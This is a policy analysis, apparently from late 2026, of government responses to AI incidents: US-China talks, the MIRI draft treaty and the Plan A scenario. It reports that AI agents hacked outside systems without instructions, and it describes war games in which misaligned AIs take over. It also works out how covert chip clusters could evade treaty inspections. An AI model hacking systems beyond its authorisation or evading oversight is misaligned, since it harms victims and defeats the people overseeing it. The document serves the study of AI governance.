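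In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, officials were already planning a meeting for September (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The incidents therefore cannot have caused the dialogue, though they may have influenced what it covered.

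The United States and China held talks in September, and after Xi's visit to Washington both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Trump told reporters at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. He said the country led China by at least a year and that he didn't want to open up American technology.

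It is unclear whether the November session took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that they were still establishing the incident channel. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese summary promised closer cooperation on AI. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session that month.

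In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Xi and Trump had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Nobody has said publicly what counts as a "major" action or how involved a human must be. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

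The agreement also had a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action but has less official backing, because only the 2024 agreement appeared in official statements. Neither restricts what an AI company does in its laboratory, where the 2026 incidents began.

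An incident channel is still worth having. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow took eight months to agree on a hotline, which reduced the risk of a misunderstanding but did not limit either side's weapons. An AI hotline would have a further weakness, because American officials can pass on only what they know, and companies have no federal duty to tell them. OpenAI itself took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have learned of the attack before Washington.

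The channel also depends on the wider relationship between the United States and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the countries' trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 and that the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

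### Who can compel whom

| Date in 2026 | Response | Who can compel whom | What remains undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September | Company pauses | Managers can stop their own staff, and OpenAI's nonprofit can halt releases | No outsider can halt training or check that it has stopped |
| From 12 September | Pledges to embed evaluators | Nobody | Evaluators may see problems but cannot halt work |
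| 26 September | US–China incident channel | Neither government can compel the other | No inspection, and no American duty to report |
| 29 September | White House accord | Nobody directly, though the FTC might act on a broken promise | Companies still decide what may proceed |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | It can only recommend, but the FTC and Justice Department can enforce existing law | A reporting duty is still under study |
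| 19 November | Understanding on military AI | Neither government can compel the other | No definitions or verification |

Most of these measures would help show what companies are building, and even for that they rely on companies to volunteer the information. The fifth task, restraining the overseers, has received the least attention. The Super Intelligence Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and the official who leads it also runs the intelligence agencies. The force's report is supposed to cover civil liberties, but no independent body has to approve the force's actions.

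### The case against binding rules, and the critics

The administration mainly argues that the United States must stay ahead. Bessent said that American frontier laboratories are the country's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump has said he is open to "reasonable" rules but not if they destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", in a speech that The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reproduces at length. Clayton favours working out rules through dialogue with the companies, and points to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve oversee financial risk.

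This concern has some merit, since officials who are still learning how these systems fail could easily write rules that are out of date before they take effect. But competition is a poor reason to oppose incident reporting, which takes a company little time and does not stop it from training anything. The argument also fits poorly with Trump's claim of a lead of at least a year, since a country that far ahead could spend a few weeks on testing and stay ahead. Bessent's statement that AI attacks come from Chinese models is even harder to reconcile with the events of the summer, when the models that broke into other organisations' systems were American.

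Clayton also argues that companies are already liable. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites. A victim could sue. Criminal prosecution would be harder, because American computer crime law mostly punishes people who break in knowingly, and knowledge is difficult to prove when an agent acted without instructions. Liability also comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a loss of control.

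Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was mainly for public relations. Wheeler's objection is the most serious, because a company could satisfy all four layers of the accord with weak controls, a narrow audit and a board committee that saw only the results of that audit.

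Supporters of the accord can answer that it could become the basis of a federal law, just as the companies' own safety frameworks became the basis of the state laws. But California's legislature wanted to write a law, whereas Trump has said AI companies should police themselves.

### What focusing events can do

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters change policy. He called some of them focusing events, meaning that they are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or suggest that worse is coming, affect a particular place or group, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The last condition gives officials and companies little chance to shape the story before their opponents hear it. Birkland found that attention alone seldom changed policy. Earthquakes led to more sustained pressure for preparedness than hurricanes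 did, partly because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and no comparable group had formed around hurricanes.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three "streams" that usually run separately but have to join for policy to change: problems that people want solved, proposals that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes public opinion and who holds office. A policy window opens when a problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join the three. It may close quickly, so an advocate without a proposal ready will probably miss it.

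Congress, for example, had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The spill made further delay hard to defend, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

The 2026 incidents were weak focusing events by Birkland's definition. They revealed a possible larger harm, but most of the direct victims were organisations, and there was no equivalent of an oil-covered coastline. More importantly, the companies often knew before anyone else did. Anthropic's earliest intrusions dated from April but became public only at the end of July, when the company could present them with its own account of what had gone wrong. A duty to report incidents quickly would therefore inform regulators and also make later incidents more likely to serve as warnings.

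Kingdon's account fits the record better. The incidents supplied a problem, and there were plenty of proposals, including the three state laws and OpenAI's plan for compulsory testing. But the political conditions for binding rules were missing, because the president opposed them and his party controlled Congress. The responses that were adopted needed only the consent of the people who would carry them out. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed quickly after India's test for much the same reason.

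The incidents did not cause everything that followed. The US-China dialogue was already under way, and Demis Hassabis had proposed an industry regulator two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The evidence that the incidents were a cause is strongest for the company pauses, the accord's clause on hacking and the task force's work on reporting. Without the incidents, there would probably still have been a dialogue with China and some kind of federal task force, but it is hard to see why OpenAI would have stopped training.

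Kingdon's theory is also difficult to refute because it can explain either outcome. If Congress acts in 2027, a supporter can say the window was open, and if it doesn't, that the streams never met. A fairer test is whether Congress acts as quickly as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which would mean by about December 2027. It is therefore too early to say that the incidents failed to produce legislation. If Congress has not passed even a reporting duty by then, the incidents will have led some companies to change their behavior, but no company will have been required to.

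### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The Associated Press had them ahead by 54 seats to 44 in the Senate with two races undecided, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants much stricter AI rules, later put the Democrats' totals at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Trump responded that he had "total veto power, so they have to come to us".

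Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely. On Wiblin's figures, an AI bill backed by every Democrat would need four Republican senators to reach 60. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the bill would then need 11 Republican senators (a quarter of them) and 40 Republican representatives (more than a fifth). Some measures might win that much support. The Senate voted almost unanimously in 2025 to drop the ban on state AI rules, and Wiblin cites polling in which almost 80 per cent of Republicans want safety rules even if they slow development. But agreeing on what a federal law should say is harder than agreeing to leave the states alone.

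Wiblin expects the widest support for stopping the theft of model weights and tightening controls on chip exports to China. He thinks protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports and shutdown mechanisms might also attract large majorities. Alternatively, Congress could put a measure into a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin would use this method to fund the federal testing centre properly. The president might demand a federal override of state AI laws in return for signing such a bill.

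From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings, summon executives and demand documents without the president's approval. Wiblin wants them to ask which models the companies are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results. If Wiblin is right that AI contributed to the Republican defeat, the chairs' authority would be the first new power to compel information from AI companies that the incidents helped bring about. That power is limited, because if a witness refuses to answer, Congress can vote to hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

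Some members of Congress want to go much further. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay, *Superintelligence is Arriving*. He wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying that "it can’t wait until 2027".

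Wiblin doubts that anything like that has the votes. He thinks it would take another event at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face, such as one that disrupted services ordinary people use. He expects a severe event to bring angrier voters, legislators who know less about AI, and a simple demand to "ban superintelligence". He therefore wants experts to draft good laws now. This matches Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready, and it would also reduce the danger that a frightened Congress passes whatever text is available.

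## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

People who want a law banning superintelligence already have draft treaties to work from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty of fifteen articles, led by the United States and China. It would halt the training of more capable AI worldwide until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both also of MIRI.

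### Fifteen articles and their models

Article I bans the development of superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so Article II also presumes that anyone who breaks the treaty's limits on training is trying to build superintelligence. A large undeclared cluster of AI chips would be illegal whatever its owner used it for, much as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

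Most of the other articles adapt older rules.

| Article | What it requires | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Limits on the size of training runs | The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons |
| V | Countries declare large chip clusters and gather them at monitored sites | START I (1991), under which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were |
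| VI | Inspectors follow new chips from the factory | The 1987 INF Treaty, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories |
| VII | Inspectors check what the chips are doing | The IAEA's cameras and seals |
| VIII | Limits on research | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it existed |
| X and XI | Short-notice inspections and deadlines for settling disputes | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
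| XV | A year's notice before a country leaves | The Outer Space Treaty |

Scher and colleagues say these precedents show that such rules are politically possible, not that they would work for AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) points out that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies do most AI development. He also compares the market for ozone-destroying chemicals, about $10 billion when governments agreed to ban them, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The two figures measure different things, but the AI industry has more to lose than the makers of those chemicals did.

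### A limit of sixteen chips

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. That limit is low even by the standards of 2025, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, but smaller ones would not. Further training of a model that predates the treaty would be limited to 10²³ operations.

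To make these limits enforceable, Article V bars anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The earlier draft that Scher discussed in his talk set the limit at eight chips.

How long would 16 chips take to reach the training limit? An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and twice as many at 8-bit precision. Suppose the owner trains at 8-bit precision, runs the chips without a break and gets half their theoretical speed. Each chip then performs about 990 trillion operations a second, and the cluster performs 1.58 × 10¹⁶. The time needed is

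10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years.

At 16-bit precision it would take four years. The table applies the 8-bit assumptions to larger clusters and gives the paper's target dates for registering them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Target date after the treaty takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
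| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

A banned training run would take two years on an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips, which makes it impractical. But the same chips would reach the 10²³ limit on retraining older models in 73 days, so someone could break that rule with a publicly available model and without an inspector present.

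The timetable leaves another gap. Article V gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit, but the paper's schedule allows two years to find those with fewer than 100 chips. A cluster of 99 chips could complete a banned training run in about 118 days, so its owner could finish several before inspectors arrived.

Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If 1 per cent of the lower figure stayed hidden, those 1,000 chips could finish a banned training run in 12 days. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 chips or more. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

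None of these breaches would be likely to produce superintelligence, because the draft treaty sets its limit below the level at which its drafters expect danger from 2025 algorithms. That gives inspectors some room for error, but better algorithms would gradually eliminate it.

### Banning research

The authors cite an estimate that the compute needed to train an AI to a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for two years, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ run with a ninth of the compute, which 16 chips could supply in 81 days. Single inventions can also cause sudden drops. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

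Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across scattered computers. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. The book's version also restricts research on every kind of AI outside machine learning.

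To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Scher still calls verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points. He warns that it would become much harder once AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would then have to find out what existing models were working on.

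An American ban might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the secrecy rule in the Atomic Energy Act is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it later dropped the case.

The paper also cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists may accept limits on their own work. Asilomar is a weak precedent because the biologists' pause was short and narrow, while this ban could last for decades and end many careers. A better model is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

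Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that limits on compute alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. They are right that the rest of the treaty needs the research ban, but the ban is also one of the parts most likely to fail, since a few people with ordinary computers could do some of the forbidden work.

### Two governments in charge

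An Executive Council would run the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. The council would appoint a director-general to lead the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency the director-general could change the limits for 30 days without the council's approval.

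To train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer in any member country would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It would have to show officials all its code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. No current frontier AI law gives officials this power, though a French or Indian company would have to reveal its methods to two foreign governments.

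The book's *Article III* shares power more widely. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member countries and a council of 15. The council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten other, elected countries, and most decisions would need only a majority. Elsewhere, the book's version permits training if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time.

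A council of two would be quicker to set up and could act faster. But it works by consensus and must approve every "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspected site, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. The book's majority rule would remove that veto, but both countries might resist it because they could be outvoted, as the Soviet Union could have been in 1946.

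Under the draft treaty, other sources of information are meant to fill the gap. The American and Chinese intelligence services would keep making their own checks, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A veto would also look suspicious, though a government might use one only to protect military secrets.

A country that suspected another of cheating would notify it, and the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was not good enough, the council could order an inspection, which the accused would have to allow within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the treaty calls "protective actions". These findings would also need consensus,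 so the procedure would work much better against a small country than against either of the two in charge.

### From sanctions to air strikes

Article XII sets out escalating enforcement measures. Except in an emergency, a country that had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence would first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

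A member would not need the council's permission to attack. It would have to limit harm to civilians where practicable, publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. It could not use the attack as a pretext to change a government or take territory, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without that country's consent.

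Countries that had never joined or had left could also be targets. A departing member would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during its year of notice. This is far stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exit clause. It is hard to imagine the United States or China complying, and the authors suggest that worried governments could add shutdown switches that let each country disable the other's chips.

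Critics may say a treaty that permits air strikes makes war more likely. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) replies that governments that understood the danger might attack anyway, and that the treaty would give them alternatives to try first. Scher and colleagues add that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. These arguments are reasonable for a weak country with one data centre, but less convincing for a nuclear-armed state, which could answer a strike with a much larger one and would have little reason to honour a promise of restraint after being bombed.

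The draft treaty also cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it covers attacks meant to prevent a future threat.

The paper cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as one precedent. After those strikes, inspectors lost track of much of Iran's enriched uranium. A strike on a data centre could likewise destroy the chips that inspectors knew about and drive the rest of the project into hiding.

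### How governments might get there

Scher and colleagues describe one possible route in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to use AI for certain purposes, including first strikes on critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks. Both countries start tracking chips and paying for research on verification.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs.
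3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world applies what they have learned and builds superintelligence safely.

The plan assumes that governments will take more demanding steps as their concern grows, and does not tie each stage to a particular event. MIRI suggests that a near miss, a popular movement or better-informed policymakers might speed this up. Any of these could explain why talks begin, but the move from the second stage to the third needs more explanation, because governments would go from exchanging information to giving up capabilities.

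By November 2026 the United States and China had carried out parts of the first two stages through their AI incident channel and their understanding on military AI. They had not agreed to report their chips or training runs to each other. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of near miss that MIRI had described two months earlier, but it did not bring the two countries to the third stage.

The United States and China would have to join first, but other countries would be needed too. The authors estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else did. To attract other countries, the draft treaty would let only members buy AI chips or run large clusters, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted members with access to nuclear fuel. Taiwan poses a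 special problem because it makes most of the chips and China claims it. The authors suggest copying Taiwan's three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The plan also depends on governments coming to believe, as the draft's preamble says, that superintelligence would lead to everyone's death. Two governments that both believed this would have little reason to cheat, so the treaty would mainly reassure each that the other was not being reckless. The treaty would be much harder to uphold if one government thought it could control superintelligence and use it to dominate the other.

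### Aguirre's route through national law

Aguirre would start with domestic laws, and an agreement between the United States and China would follow. In *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes caps on the compute used to train and run AI, with a training limit of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and competence, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

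This route has a clear practical advantage because a legislature can pass a cap without a rival's permission. The cap would also force companies to measure and report their compute, as inspectors would later need them to. Aguirre thinks a country has good reason to stop its own companies from building something nobody can control, whatever other countries do. But Scher and colleagues estimate that rivals could catch up within months, so a country acting alone would have the same reason as companies to be reluctant to pause.

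Aguirre's higher limit would also disrupt the industry less, so it would be easier to enact. But if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, in a little over six years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as a run of 10²⁷ does today. His limit would therefore have to fall over time or come with restrictions on research like those MIRI proposes.

### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up some benefits of better AI, ending the American lead and imposing losses on companies and investors, and that inspections could expose secrets. They also accept that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, and suggest narrow powers, international control and openness as protections. But they consider the present course more dangerous, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one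 and ten people might end up in charge of it.

Their comparison holds only if superintelligence is coming and someone could control it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, the world would get the monitoring without avoiding any harm. The protections are also weak, because the draft sets up no court where a researcher or company could challenge a decision.

To limit the loss of benefits, the treaty would let people keep using existing models and could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars from the training limit. Going decades without better general-purpose AI would still be a great loss. The drafters justify it by arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans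 at every task. But the treaty's value depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and the drafters say it is hard to predict how well verification and enforcement would work.

They reject the cheaper policy of building up society's defences, because some attacks may always be easier to carry out than to stop. Biological weapons are their main example. Even where defenders could eventually win, perhaps in cybersecurity, attackers might have a dangerous head start. This is a good argument against relying on defences alone, though governments would also need them under the treaty in case someone cheated.

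The objection about delay has strengthened the most since the draft was written. The proposal lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. It acknowledges that once a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as the training of its successors, which requires more intrusive inspection. A treaty signed now would need rules for running models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classified as a critical cyber risk, but the draft has few such rules.

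## The imagined US-China deal in AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The deal lets the training of more capable models continue for much of the 2030s under rules that each government can check, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would halt it. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". It was released on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), two days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

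### Writing out the years

Unlike most policy papers, which only argue for a rule, Plan A tells the year-by-year history of a world that adopts one, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, calls this method scenario scrutiny and discussed it on a Lawfare podcast. To write the story, an advocate must decide who inspects which building and what a government does when someone turns its inspectors away. If the advocate cannot write a believable version, the policy is probably missing a step.

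The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains the scenario's assumptions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The scenario assumes that American leaders make good decisions, while everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when it benefits them. It is therefore a better test of how the deal would work than of whether it is politically feasible. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a late July interview with Kokotajlo, reports that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

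The team has also run about 100 war games, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the United States and China already agreed in principle on something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but some still failed. In one, the players limited how much compute companies could use for AI development but did not require them to publish their research. Safety research stalled, a new administration lifted the limits, and AIs with goals their makers had not intended took over. About ten games run by the team that wrote the plan can reveal unforeseen failures, but they cannot show how likely any outcome is.

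### From the 2028 election to 2040

The story starts in a world much like 2026. In 2027 and 2028, AI agents improve and AI companies get richer, but people still have to manage the agents. A series of alarms convinces American officials that they cannot control AI while the race with China continues, and AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 election. The new president has five options.

| Plan | What the United States does |
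|---|---|
| D | Lets the companies race |
| C | Spends its lead over China on a few months of extra safety work |
| B | Does the same, and sabotages Chinese AI to protect the lead |
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down, which each side can verify |
| S | Shuts down the development of new models |

The president chooses Plan A. China accepts the deal because its leaders share some of the American worries and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. In the companion short stories about Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance.

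In 2029 all new training stops for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. Training then resumes under a limit on how capable models may be, which both countries raise at the same time. By the mid-2030s AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession, and the governments hold it at that level for several years. The economy keeps growing, by about 85 per cent a year in 2032 and 2033. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a public dividend.

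The governments pause at this level because they think they can still contain such systems. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies and countries watch for anything suspicious. Meanwhile, vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on making superintelligence safe, and the pause could continue if they failed.

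Around 2040, once everyone is confident that the AIs share human goals, governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons and attempted coups. Elected and party leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Alexander explains that by then the main remaining danger would come from people. But the handover is an awkward ending for a plan to keep AI under human control, because people would deliberately give up some of that control and might not be able to take it back. It also conflicts with the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

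### Finding the chips

The deal has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. The first step is joint control over new AI chips. Only a few companies design them, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few make them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and would both send inspectors to the factories. Alexander calls this step easy, which seems optimistic because Taiwan would have to admit Chinese inspectors to the factories that American companies depend on.

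Each government would then declare the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are huge and use as much electricity as a power station produces. Inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The owners would move them to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites", where the other side's auditors could inspect them.

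Smuggling could make this count inaccurate even if both governments were honest. Kokotajlo points out that China may not know where all its smuggled chips are, so it could not prove that it had no secret project. He says that for a deal, it matters more that Beijing can find China's chips than that Washington can. He would therefore have the United States either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

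### Publishing the research

The licensed data centres would either serve customers, whose conversations would stay private, or train models. The training centres would publish logs of their activity as it happened, so that anyone could see how companies built each model and what goals they gave it. Kokotajlo argued for published logs against some of his co-authors, who thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. A company audited once a month could misbehave between visits, and an expert there might be able to pass off dangerous work as safety research. Published logs would let rival companies and foreign governments check as well.

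Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports open research because scientists could learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. A reader on the AI Futures Project's discussion page would instead let only researchers with security clearances learn about new methods, because publishing a much more efficient way to build AI would give it to everyone. Another participant replied that the American and Chinese governments would then both have the method and could use it secretly. Secrecy might keep a dangerous method from small groups, but it would do little to reassure either government about the other.

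Over the first year or two, other countries with major AI programmes or important parts of the chip supply chain would join the deal, forming a group called the Consortium. Kokotajlo insists that it would not be a global regulator, because each government would regulate its own companies while the others watched. But according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, companies would have to publish new algorithms, and the Consortium would collectively decide which were too dangerous to use. In practice, the governments would probably bargain over each case.

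### What a hidden project could do

If inspectors track 98.5 per cent of the world's chips, a cheat could have at most the other 1.5 per cent. With no change in methods, that share would need

100 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67

times as long as all the chips together to do the same computation. A job that would take every AI chip in the world one year would take the hidden ones 67 years.

Yet Alexander reports that the authors expect a hidden project to need only somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. One reason is that its methods would improve as it worked. Kokotajlo assumes it would take many improvements from the open projects, which publish everything. The table shows how much this could shorten the 67-year job if the hidden chips stayed the same but their output grew steadily each year.

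| Yearly improvement in methods | Time for the hidden chips to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 67 years |
| 10 per cent | 21 years |
| 30 per cent | 11 years |
| Twofold | 5.6 years |
| Threefold | 3.9 years |

An improvement of 30 per cent a year gives a figure close to the one in AI 2040: Plan A. The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite for recent years would leave less than four years. A sudden invention would also shorten the time, and one as big as the transformer would by itself cut it from 67 years to less than ten. The deal therefore has to track chips and also slow the discovery of better methods, and publishing research makes that discovery harder to slow.

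The table is a simplification. A real hidden project would probably do better than its share of chips suggests, because research does not slow in exact proportion to compute, and because a secret project could put all of its chips into research while companies use many of theirs to serve customers. But the job might require more than one year of the world's compute. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its model of covert projects a "current best guess". A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that inventions that work on far less compute than the leading companies use have been rare.

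A long wait also gives spies time to find the project. If they had an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing it each month, they would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding it within ten years. In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo mentions 100,000 chips as a possible size for a covert project, and Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites a tenth that size.

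Ordinary computers are less of a worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest successful training run on scattered machines was about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, and even that used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could use secretly.

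Kokotajlo also responds to people who fear a small hidden project. He argues that if such a project could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects, with many more chips, could probably do so in a few months. Anyone who believes a small project could succeed should therefore be even more worried about the present race. This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to racing, but it doesn't show that the deal would be stable, because a government with the same belief would also have a strong reason to cheat.

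### Which devices exist

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo disputed the interviewer's claim that Plan A needed verification technology that did not exist at scale. He said inspectors could visit every declared data centre today and check by hand that the chips were there and switched off. This would be very expensive, because the chips could not serve customers while they were off. New verification devices would let the chips keep running.

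| Method | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors confirm that declared chips are switched off | Possible now |
| Retrofit kits that let a data centre run models but not carry out large training runs | Still to be built for use at scale |
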